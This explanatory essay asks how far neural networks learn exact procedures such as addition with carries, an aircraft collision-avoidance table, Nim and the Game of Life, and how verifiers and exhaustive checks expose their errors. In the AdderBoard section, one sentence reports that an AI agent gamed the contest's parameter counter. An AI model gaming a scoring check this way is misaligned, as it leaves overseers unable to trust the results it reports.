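There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. Testing a model on all of them would take more than 3,000 years at a billion sums a second, so researchers usually test a sample.

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) describes a network that seemed to have learned binary addition completely. The network, called a Neural GPU, writes its input onto a grid and repeatedly applies the same local operations. It repeats them more times for longer inputs, so longer sums get more computation without extra parameters. After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, it made no errors in tests of addition and multiplication on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. An older type of recurrent network got only 73% of 25-bit sums right and none at 100 bits. However, Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 versions for each result, and usually only a few worked at 2,000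 bits.

A year later, in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found that their networks usually failed at addition when a carry had to travel through more than about 20 columns. In the binary sum 0111…1 + 1, for example, a single carry runs almost the whole length of the number. The networks still got more than 99% of random long sums right, even when one wrong digit in a hundred counted as a failure.

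Random tests rarely include sums with long carries. In binary, a carry starts in a column where both bits are 1, which has a one in four chance. It passes through the next column if that column's two bits differ, which has a one in two chance. A carry therefore has about a one in a million chance of passing through 20 columns in a row. Even among random 2,000-bit sums, only about one in 2,000 contains a carry that goes this far.

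A faulty addition rule that drops any carry after it has passed through 20 columns gives the same answers as the ordinary rule for every sum of two 20-bit numbers. A learner therefore could not determine which rule to use from those sums, even if every label were correct. The two rules also agree on nearly all longer random sums, so a researcher could not tell from a good test score which one the network had learned.

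Adding difficult examples to the training data did not solve the problem. A carry in a 20-digit number can span at most 20 columns, and networks trained on such carries usually handled 20 columns but not 30. Price and colleagues also trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points. In 94% of cases, the error rate passed 50% once carries reached 7 to 9 digits. About 5.5% of the networks handled carries of at least 33 digits, and the best handled 112. All the networks had the same data and training method, so the differences in what they learned came only from their random starting points.

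One network trained to multiply could multiply 2 by 2, but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another got 38 of the 100 possible products of single digits wrong when the digits were padded this way, even though such networks did well on random 100-digit numbers.

### Sums longer than the training examples

Ordinary transformers still do poorly at length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a standard transformer learned to add 20-digit numbers but got no 100-digit sums right. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) compares six designs that all reached 100% accuracy per digit on sums of one to eight digits. At 32 digits, they got only 15% to 17% of digits right, even though the test supplied the correct earlier digits at each step. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized)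 Chain-of-Thought* (2026) concludes that generalising to much longer inputs remains hard to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning.

One remedy is to build part of the rule into the network. *Rational Transductors* proposes a model with a component that tracks a state, such as whether there is a carry, and this model learned the exact carry rule. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that plain transformers struggle with longer binary sums unless the input includes hints about each digit's position. Such changes make the right procedure easier to find without adding new facts about addition.

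Training on related tasks or for longer can help too. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that a model could add longer numbers if it also trained on longer versions of related tasks, such as adding digits without carrying, though the results varied noticeably between random starts. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), models that trained for longer handled longer sums better.

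The grids of Zhechev and Walas suggest that a little data might be enough. After training on numbers of up to 3 bits, the grids got at least 98% of the output bits right on numbers of up to 8 bits. Grids trained on 2 bits did worse, and their accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Zhechev and Walas propose that this is because 3 bits is the smallest size with a middle column, which can both receive a carry and pass one on. They have not tested this explanation, but if it is right, the training data must include every step of the procedure but need not include every length.

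Researchers now often test long carries deliberately. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that first trained on sums of up to 10 digits, then on their own answers to sums of up to 19 digits. The test included at least 500 sums for every carry length. Models that wrote the answer from the units digit upwards were nearly perfect at every carry length. Those that wrote it in the usual order fell to 80% accuracy when a carry ran through all 20 columns. They had to work out the effect of every carry before writing the first digit.

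Carries also seem to determine which arithmetic is hard to learn. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trained transformers to compute 3n + 1 in different number bases. The transformers learned most easily in bases divisible by 3, where carries are simplest. When the task changed to 5n + 1, bases divisible by 5 became the easy ones. The length of the numbers had no consistent effect.

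A network can carry out a procedure very close to ordinary addition and still make errors. In the 8-bit adders that Zhechev and Walas checked, carries move from column to column much as they do in ordinary addition, but a few of the 65,536 pairs give wrong sums. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a model with 95% accuracy on addition has completely failed to understand it, because a child who understands addition doesn't occasionally get 2 + 2 wrong. This is a fair objection to treating a high score as proof that a model has learned the rule, but the conclusion is too strong.

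### The smallest transformers that add

Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. It began when Papailiopoulos gave the task to two AI coding agents, which trained networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Entrants may train the weights or choose them by hand. To pass, a network must answer correctly on at least 99% of a test set of 10 special cases and 10,000 random pairs.

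| Network | Parameters | Correct in the contest's test |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest trained network on the leaderboard | 62 | 100% |
| Trained by Zarechnev | 57 | 100% |
| Smallest hand-set network on the leaderboard | 10 | 100% |
| Designed by an AI agent, in *Infinity Machine* | 5 | 100% |

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes the 57-parameter network. Even at 32 bits per parameter, it could hold only about 1,800 bits, enough to store the answers to about 50 sums. It answered 10,010 sums correctly, so it must be computing them. A large network could store far more answers, so the same score alone would be weaker evidence that it had learned a general procedure.

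Judging by the test, the hand-set networks can represent addition with very few parameters, but training may not find the right values. Zarechnev calculated that training needed about 1.4 times as many parameters as the best hand-set networks of 36 to 40 parameters. That is nearly six times as many as the 10-parameter network. These ratios are rough because the designs differ and the contest doesn't count fixed codes for the positions of digits. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes the AI agent's five-parameter design, also reports that the agent gamed the parameter counter in its next session.

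Zarechnev's experiments also show how much the choice of correct examples can matter. Long carries are very rare in random sums, so Zarechnev added many more sums with long carries early in training, then reduced their share on a fixed schedule. All three runs of a 74-parameter network learned to add this way, compared with only about one in ten runs of a 75-parameter network trained earlier with fewer of these examples and a less stable schedule. Every label was correct under both methods, though three runs are a small sample.

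A perfect score in the contest is still weaker evidence than a complete check. In decimal addition, a carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten for random digits. A network that failed whenever a carry had to pass through six or more columns would have about a 98% chance of making no mistakes on 10,000 random pairs. The ten special cases include the longest carries, so they might reveal this flaw, but a network could fail all ten and still pass with a score of 99.9%. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) argues that examples are generally a poor way to certify a network that is even slightly larger than its task requires.

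The models with perfect scores passed the special cases, which is good evidence that they can handle long carries. But there are 45 billion pairs of ten-digit numbers in which a carry starts in the units column and runs through all the others. Only about one in 220,000 random samples of 10,000 pairs would include any of these pairs.

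## An aircraft collision table compressed into a network

A network can make errors on inputs it was trained on if it is much smaller than the table it must reproduce. Engineers ran into this problem with ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its advice comes from a table of more than two gigabytes, which is too large for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained small networks to approximate it. The table has a label for every state it covers, so neither wrong labels nor missing examples can explain a network's errors on those states.

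### How the table gets its scores

ACAS Xu chooses between five instructions, called advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course, and the other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, by seven numbers: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

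The table gives each advisory a score in every state. Dynamic programming computes the scores by working backwards, much as minimax does, but with chance in place of a perfect opponent. The score of a left turn, for example, combines its immediate penalty with the average score of the states that might follow, assuming the best advisory is chosen from then on.

Suppose that turning carries a penalty of 1 point and leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, while flying straight carries no penalty and leaves a 1 in 100 chance. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, the expected penalty is 1.1 points for turning and 10 for flying straight, so the best advisory is to turn. If the penalty for a collision is only 50 points, flying straight is better, with an expected penalty of 0.5 points against 1.005 for turning.

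The table is therefore exact only relative to a model of flight, which includes the designers' penalties and their assumptions about how aircraft move. Aircraft that followed the table still had a near mid-air collision in about 1.5 of every 10,000 simulated encounters with noisy sensors. The designers also changed the scores after finding that the system often interrupted a turn with "clear of conflict" before the threat had passed. A network that perfectly copied the old table would have had the same fault.

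### Two gigabytes into 2.4 megabytes

The table covers 120 million states and holds 600 million scores. Engineers had already reduced it to 1/180 of its original size by removing states where the scores change smoothly. Julian and colleagues estimate that older aircraft computers could hold about 120 megabytes. They first tried decision trees, which sort states by a series of yes/no questions, but the advisories from trees of up to 100 megabytes differed from the table's in more than 6% of states.

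A single network with about 600,000 parameters did better, using only 2.4 megabytes. It disagreed with the table in 2.02% of the 120 million states, or about 2.4 million. The network could not have memorised the advisories one by one, because its parameters hold only 19 million bits. Naming one of five advisories takes about 2.3 bits, so listing them for every state would take about 280 million bits if they followed no pattern. The compression works because neighbouring states usually have similar scores.

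In many states the two best advisories have almost equal scores, so a tiny error can reverse their order. If the true scores are 10.0 and 9.9 and the network outputs 9.9 and 10.0, it picks the wrong advisory although each score is off by only 0.1. Julian and colleagues therefore used a loss function with a heavier penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other. In states where the table's best advisory is a turn, this raised agreement with the table from 72–74% to 90–94%. These figures also suggest that the error rate is higher than the overall 2% in states where the aircraft has to act.

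The single network took 50 times as long as the table to give an answer. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks of about 11,000 parameters each, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one runs at a time, so the array is slightly faster than the table, and it uses no more memory than the single network.

Two results are good evidence that the compressed networks had little capacity to spare. When the researchers gradually removed 60% of the single network's connections, retraining it along the way, its error rate doubled, whereas image networks can often lose 90% without harm. The small networks also had trouble with a penalty that the table applies to "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty makes the scores jump at the edge of a band of states, and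 a network, which computes a continuous function, needs many of its parameters to approximate a jump. When Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output by formula, the network fitted the scores better everywhere, including outside the band.

### Errors on the training table itself

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) trained networks on a complete table and tested them on the same entries. The developers of ACAS Xu could not release its training data for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard generated a similar table by modifying HorizontalCAS, a related open-source system. They fixed the previous advisory at "weak right" and the time to loss of vertical separation at 5 seconds. The resulting table covered 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for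 each aircraft, or 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5, with 50 units each | 7, with 100 units each |
| Parameters | about 10,800 | about 61,700 |
| States where its advisory matches the table's | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| States where it differs | about 26,900 | about 12,600 |

Irreducible error is zero here because each state has one set of scores. Estimation error is also zero because the test contains no unseen states. The disagreements must come from approximation or optimisation error, and from the mismatch between a loss based on scores and a test based only on the best advisory. The experiment does not separate these causes. The large network made fewer than half as many errors, which suggests that capacity mattered, but larger networks are also often easier to train.

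A bigger network could remove the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues' construction can represent any choice of advisory for all 860,672 states with about 1.7 million weights of unlimited precision. That is 28 times the size of the large network and would defeat much of the purpose of compressing the table. The designers accept the approximation error in order to save memory.

### Rounding inputs to the table

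Training data that covers every entry in the table still doesn't cover every situation in flight. An aircraft's speed can be 130, but the table has entries only for 50, 100, 150 and 200. A network gives an answer for 130, but there is no label to check it against.

Jia and Rinard's remedy is to round every input to a point in the table before it reaches the network. For example, 130 becomes 150. Rounding doesn't change points already in the table, so designers can add it to a trained network without changing the network's answers at those points. The rounding step made the networks about 2% slower.

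After rounding, the network can receive only 860,672 different inputs, so a computer can run it on all of them. On a single processor core, the small network took 0.384 seconds to check this way, and the large network took 0.866. At the same speed, checking 120 million states would take one or two minutes. One pass can check any number of safety rules.

For comparison, Jia and Rinard used ReluVal, a verifier that checks whole ranges of continuous inputs. They chose a rule about nearby intruders that covers only 60 of the table's states. Checking those 60 states took 0.002 seconds for either network. ReluVal took 0.622 seconds for the small network and 171 seconds for the large one, even though it used several cores. The two checks are not equivalent, because ReluVal also covers every input between the table points, which the rounded system never uses.

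The paper reports how long the check took, which is strong evidence about the speed of enumeration. It doesn't report whether the networks passed, so the experiment provides no evidence that they obey the rule. The paper also describes the required advisory as "strong left" in one place and "weak right" in another.

Rounding doesn't remove the 26,900 and 12,600 disagreements, but enumeration lists them all, so a designer could store the right scores for just those states. For the small network, the corrections would take about 0.6 megabytes, compared with 17 for the whole table. For the 2.4 million disagreements of Julian and colleagues' single network, they would take about 57 megabytes, within the limit of 120. These are rough estimates that ignore the time needed to search the list. The combined system would choose the table's advisory at every table point, though its scores at the uncorrected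 points would still be approximate.

Listing every point is practical only when there are few input variables, because each added variable multiplies the number of points. Even a 32-by-32 image in which each pixel is either black or white has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible versions.

### Ten rules for the original networks

Without rounding, a check of the ACAS Xu networks has to cover infinitely many inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues developed a method for this in *Reluplex* (2017) and applied it to an early version of the 45 networks. Each network has 300 hidden units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If we know which units do which, the network reduces to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can check whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output.

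A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns, too many to check one by one. Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input, repairs mismatches as it searches, and considers the unit's on and off cases separately only if the repairs keep failing. It also rules out cases by tracking the range of each value. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x − 2) is always off if x is at most 1. Once Reluplex had set about a tenth of the units to on or off, the ranges often determined the states of all the rest. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

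The researchers tested ten rules by searching for an input that breaks each one. If the search shows that no such input exists, the rule holds for the whole region.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. With a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | Held for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Held for 1 network; 35 violated it |
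| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Both held for all 42 networks tested |
| 5. With a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Held for the 1 network tested |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer in time |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advisory, the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | The 1 network tested violated it |
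| 9. With a nearby intruder, the advisory changes from "weak right" to "strong left" | Held for the 1 network tested |
| 6 and 10. Two more checks for consistent advice in a particular region | Both held for the 1 network tested |

The 35 violations of rule 2 turned out to be acceptable. ACAS Xu strongly favours repeating its previous advisory, so it may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. Rule 2 was a poor description of what the designers wanted.

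The violation of rule 8 was a compression error. Katz and colleagues found an input on which the network's advisory was inconsistent with the table's, which confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had shown. They expected retraining to correct it. No new labels were needed, since the table already had the right answer.

A network can obey all ten rules and still disagree with the table in many states, because each rule covers only a chosen region and often allows several advisories. Yang and Rinard's *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) sets a stricter standard by requiring an upper limit on the network's error for every input of interest. Their network estimates a camera's position from simulated images of a road. They divided the possible positions into small tiles, then calculated the range of true answers for each tile and a range that contains all the network's outputs.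 If the true position in a tile is between 10.0 and 10.1 and the output is between 9.8 and 10.4, the error there is at most 0.4. The method requires a complete description of the possible scenes and of how the camera turns them into images, which researchers seldom have outside a simulation.

### When a proof and a program disagree

Proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round each result to a limited number of digits. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Two programs that run the same network but add the terms in a different order can therefore produce different scores. If two advisories are nearly tied, the programs can choose different ones.

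The verifier has the same problem. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and reset the calculation when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. Jia and Rinard cite a report that Reluplex sometimes produces false counterexamples. Enumeration avoids the problem if it runs the same program used on the aircraft, or an accurate simulation of it. The result then accounts for all the rounding that will occur in use, but it may not hold for a different program or processor.

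### Whether a disagreement matters in flight

The agreement figures count a disagreement over a near-tie the same as a dangerous mistake. They also weight every state in the table equally, although aircraft encounter some states far more often than others. ACAS Xu averages scores over several states that fit its uncertain sensor readings, so an error at one isolated point may not change the advice.

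Simulated flights are more informative. Julian and colleagues ran 10 million encounters with the updated table and with three versions of the 45 networks.

| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.70% |
| First version of the networks | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.75% |
| Penalty removed from the training data and added back by formula | 1,564 | 61.0% | 4.35% |
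| Final version | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.14% |

The first version of the network had 25% more near-collisions than the table, so its errors mattered. The final version had 21 fewer near-collisions than the table, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but it still reversed the direction of a turn more often than the table did.

Julian and colleagues achieved the improvement in the last row by training the networks to favour the advisory that is best after ACAS Xu adjusts the scores. The system makes these adjustments before it chooses an advisory, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early. The special loss function had widened the gap between the best advisory and the runner-up, so the adjustments changed the networks' choices less often than the table's. A network could therefore match the table's best advisory in every state before the adjustments and still give different advice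 after them. Agreement figures would not show this difference.

Some disagreements may be improvements. In an earlier test with 1.5 million encounters, the single network had 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table it copied. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the gaps between table points. The table uses the scores of the nearest point, so its advice changes abruptly halfway between two points, while the network's scores change smoothly. They show one encounter in which the network gave its alert seven seconds earlier and avoided a near-collision that occurred with the table. This is a selected example, but the totals support the explanation.

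Rounding the inputs would remove this advantage. Jia and Rinard argue that rounding is safe because the table already uses the nearest point and does well in simulation, but they did not simulate flights with their own rounded networks. They note that designers could round to a finer grid than the table's and let the network fill in the extra points. Those points would have no labels, so designers could check the network's outputs there against safety rules but not against the right answers.

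### What verifiers can do now

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verifiers, and the tools have improved greatly since 2017. Reluplex took about four and a half days of computing to prove rule 1 for 41 networks. Developers now compare their tools in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The following year's competition included the ten ACAS Xu rules as 186 problems. It applied rules 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and limited each problem to 116 seconds.

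*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three tools solved all 186 cases. One of them, Vibecheck, was built by its developers over two months with an AI coding agent. The tested rule held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Judging by the order of the published results, 39 of the failures concern rule 2, a rule that Katz and colleagues had judged harmless to break. Six others seem to come from applying rules 3 and 4 to three networks that the original definitions left out.

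Larger networks are still difficult to verify. In one set of 60 problems, tools must determine whether small changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer. The best tool solved 38, even though the classifier had been trained specifically to make such proofs easier. The organisers had deliberately included some problems that a leading verifier could not settle in 1,000 seconds.

Verifiers also make mistakes. If a tool reports that a rule fails, it can supply an input that breaks the rule, and anyone can run the network on that input to check. A report that the rule always holds is harder to check. In the 2026 competition, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about small image transformers, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT received full points because no tool produced a counterexample. It may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. In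 the 2023 competition, another verifier, Marabou, also reported a perfect result on image transformers, which the organisers later found to be unsound.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers for such bugs. It uses 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at 206 chosen inputs and to resist the usual searches for errors everywhere else. A verifier that reports no errors near one of those inputs must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition.

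Rounded arithmetic causes disputes in the competition as well. The competition used to accept counterexamples that met the required conditions only to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a rule while another found a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to meet the conditions exactly and run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that in borderline cases the verdict can still depend on that software.

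In the competition's text problems, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units then sorts the sentences into two classes. The verifiers check only the classifier, which is much smaller than a modern language model.

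## Nim, the Game of Life and chess endgames: exact rules that training can miss

A network large enough to compute a rule exactly can still make errors, because training may not find the right parameters. The collision-avoidance networks are a poor test of this, since they were probably too small to reproduce their table exactly. Nim and the Game of Life are better tests, because researchers have written down small networks that compute their rules perfectly. Simple chess endgames have complete tables of correct play to check a network against.

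### The winning rule in Nim

Nim starts with several piles of counters. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published the complete solution in 1901. To use it, a player writes the size of each pile in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If any column has an odd number of 1s, the player to move can win by making them all even. Otherwise, the player to move will lose against best play.

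Take piles of 3, 4 and 5:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the twos column is odd, so the player should reduce the pile of 3 to 1, which is the only winning move of the 12 available. The opponent must then change exactly one pile, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can make them all even again. The empty board has no 1s, so all its columns are even, and the player who keeps doing this takes the last counter.

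### Why parity gives training so little to follow

The rule depends on parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. If we see nine of ten random binary digits, the hidden digit is equally likely to make the total odd or even, so the nine give no information about the parity. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call this property "statistical neutrality" and contrast it with chess, where part of the board usually gives some indication of who is winning. For example, a player with an extra queen in the visible half is probably ahead.

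Gradient descent depends on partial progress, because it strengthens a network's response to a few digits only if those digits correlate with the right answer. When the digits are random, no group of them correlates with parity unless it includes every digit that parity depends on. A network with random initial parameters therefore gets almost no signal about how to improve, and the problem gets worse as the number of digits grows.

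### Learning Nim by self-play

Zhou and Riis trained a system to play Nim, modelling it on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search explores the positions that might follow. The five-pile board started with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-pile board added a pile of 11, and the seven-pile board added piles of 11 and 13.

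On five piles, the network's suggested moves were much better than random, but on seven they were almost indistinguishable from random. Its predictions of who would win were right 90% of the time on five piles, just over 60% on six and about 50% on seven. A network that always predicted a win for the player to move would also be right 90% of the time on five piles, because by Bouton's rule that player is losing in only 384 of the 3,840 positions.

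The trained system made bad mistakes even on the smallest board. With piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the pile of 9. The network gave 97.4% of its probability to taking 8. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in every position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one pile of 2 counters and a hundred piles of 1. A champion can memorise the opening move of taking both counters from the pile of 2. An expert must also handle any position that could follow, which means working out the parity of up to a hundred piles.

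The data in this experiment were far from perfect. The system labelled positions according to who won its own games, so a winning position got the wrong label whenever the player went on to lose. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that a modest rate of wrong labels could leave a network doing no better than guessing on parity.

The revised version of the paper includes two control experiments on the five-pile board. In one, the researchers replaced the network with lookup tables and kept the rest of the system the same. The tables identified the best move about twice as often as the network had, but were no better at estimating who would win. In the other, each player owned certain piles and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which doesn't involve parity, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. These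 results are good evidence that parity was a large part of the difficulty. Neither experiment used correct labels, so the results don't show that the network would have failed with them.

### A 25-parameter network for the Game of Life

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. All other cells die or stay dead.

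Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, give a network with 25 parameters that computes this rule exactly. For each cell, let n be the number of live neighbours, and let c be 1 if the cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. Two hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, n + 0.1c − 3)

h₂ = max(0, n + c − 2)

and the next unit computes max(0, h₂ − 10h₁). Its output is 1 if the cell will be alive and 0 if it will be dead:

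| Live neighbours, n | Cell now, c | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

The output is 0 in all the remaining cases, because h₂ is zero when a cell has fewer than two live neighbours and h₁ is even larger when it has more than four.

The researchers then trained 64 networks of exactly this shape, starting from random parameters. They trained each network on a million random 32-by-32 boards, each labeled with its correct next step. Only three of the 64 (4.7%) learned the rule.

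This is almost entirely optimisation error. A cell's next state depends on nine cells, so there are only 2⁹ = 512 cases to learn, and a million boards contain about a billion labelled examples. The labels were all correct and the network could represent the rule, so the other 61 networks failed because training didn't find the right parameters.

Larger networks did better. More than half learned the rule when they had at least three times as many units in each hidden layer. Reaching that success rate when predicting two steps ahead took four times as many units. For three or more steps, fewer than half succeeded even with 24 times as many.

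Springer and Kenyon explain this by the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that training succeeds when a small part of a network happens to start with suitable parameters. A larger network has more small parts, so it is more likely that one of them will start this way. In line with the hypothesis, training failed about 20% of the time when they took initial parameters that had led to success and reversed the sign of just one.

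The choice of correct examples also mattered. When each cell in the training boards had a 35% chance of being alive, 14% of the smallest networks learned the rule, about twice the rate at 40% and three times the rate at 30%. Cells are most likely to be alive at the next step when about 38% are alive now, so boards near this density contain many examples of birth and survival. At much lower or higher densities, a network can reduce its loss by predicting that nearly every cell will be dead.

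### Training methods that found the rule

Ahmed and Davis (2026) later found, in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, that small networks can learn Life reliably with a different non-linear step. They kept the same minimal layout and compared max(0, x) with nine other functions. Networks using max(0, x) failed in all 16 runs. Networks that squared the value instead, also with 25 parameters, succeeded in 94% of runs. Networks using a second-degree polynomial with adjustable coefficients succeeded in all 128 runs, with 34 trainable parameters, or 29 when the researchers froze some weights.

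Squaring suits this rule because one squared unit can separate the cells that will live from all others, whereas the original network needs two units that balance each other precisely. Let s be the number of live neighbours, plus 0.5 if the cell itself is alive. The cell will be alive at the next step exactly when s is 2.5, 3 or 3.5, so (s − 3)² is at most 0.25 for cells that will live and at least 1 for all others.

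Increasing network size was therefore not the only remedy for the failures Springer and Kenyon observed. But even the polynomial networks depended on their data. When 95% of the cells were alive at the start, most boards were completely dead one step later, and every design Ahmed and Davis tested at this density failed. They counted a run as successful if it made no mistakes on 304 test boards, which is strong evidence but not an exhaustive check.

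Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, trained a network of logic gates on all 512 possible neighbourhoods, and it learned the rule perfectly. Each gate takes two inputs. During training, it holds a probability for each of the 16 possible operations, such as "and" or "or", and gradient descent adjusts these probabilities. Afterwards, each gate keeps only its most probable operation. Because the training set contained every possible input, a perfect score on it rules out errors on any input. The circuit was much larger than the 25-parameter network, with 336 active gates out of 3,199.

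In this case, gradient descent on perfect and complete data found a solution with no errors, which is a counterexample to the claim that training must leave errors.

### Networks that nobody trained

Another way to find out whether a network can represent a game is to set its weights directly. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, construct networks for a series of games from their rules, without gradient descent or training examples.

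The networks combine simple logical units. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) is 1 only if all three inputs are 1, so it can detect that three conditions hold at once. Nim also needs a unit for parity. For two binary digits a and b, the expression

max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1)

is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. The Nim network applies this to each column of the piles' binary digits and gives the highest score to a move that makes every column even. The parity that self-play training struggled with therefore takes only a few units to write down.

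Tic-tac-toe has no such formula, so its network ranks moves by a list of priorities: win, block, create two threats, and so on. Each priority has at least 100 times the weight of the next, so a winning move always scores higher than a move with any combination of lesser advantages. This ranking puts a bad move first in 80 of the 4,520 unfinished positions. For each of these, the network has an "override", a unit that activates only in that position and raises the right move's score above all the others.

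For example, to recognise the input 101, a unit can compute max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). The result is 1 for 101 and 0 for every other three-digit input. The overrides form a lookup table inside the network. The builder solves the game by exhaustive search and adds an entry wherever the priorities lead to a wrong move.

| Game | Positions | Overrides | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles of up to 7 | 512 | 0 | 4,323 | Wins from all 448 winning positions |
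| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | 15,781 | Never loses, moving first or second |
| Connect Four on 4 columns and 5 rows, three in a row to win | 104,399 | 751 | 62,363 | Gets the best possible result from every position |

Garrido Merchán checked these networks against separately written solvers and tested them against every legal reply, so the results are exact. They show that flawless networks for these games exist, but not that gradient descent would produce them.

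### Hand-set networks for chess endgames

The same method did much worse on two chess endgames, king and rook against a lone king and king and queen against a lone king. The stronger side can force mate within 16 moves with a rook and within 10 with a queen. Garrido Merchán computed a complete table for each endgame by working backwards from checkmate, then checked each network's move in every legal position against the table. The networks also played 3,000 full games each against an opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network.

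| | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Positions checked | 175,168 | 144,508 |
| Chooses a legal move | 100% | 100% |
| Gives mate when it can do so at once | 84.9% | 100% |
| Chooses a move that brings mate closer | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Wins the full game | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The fourth row is a strict measure, since a move can keep a winning position without bringing mate closer. But the networks also played poorly in full games. The rook network lost its rook for nothing in 58.5% of games, and the queen network usually kept its queen but reached the move limit without giving mate.

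These two networks ranked moves by general priorities and had no overrides. When Claude Opus 5 attempted the same task, it also built versions that stored the distance to mate for every position. Those versions forced mate from all 175,168 rook positions within the theoretical limit of 16 moves, and from all 144,508 queen positions within the limit of 10. They did this without searching ahead, although Garrido Merchán attributes the first networks' poor results to their inability to search. The builders failed to find a compact set of rules that could replace the stored distances.

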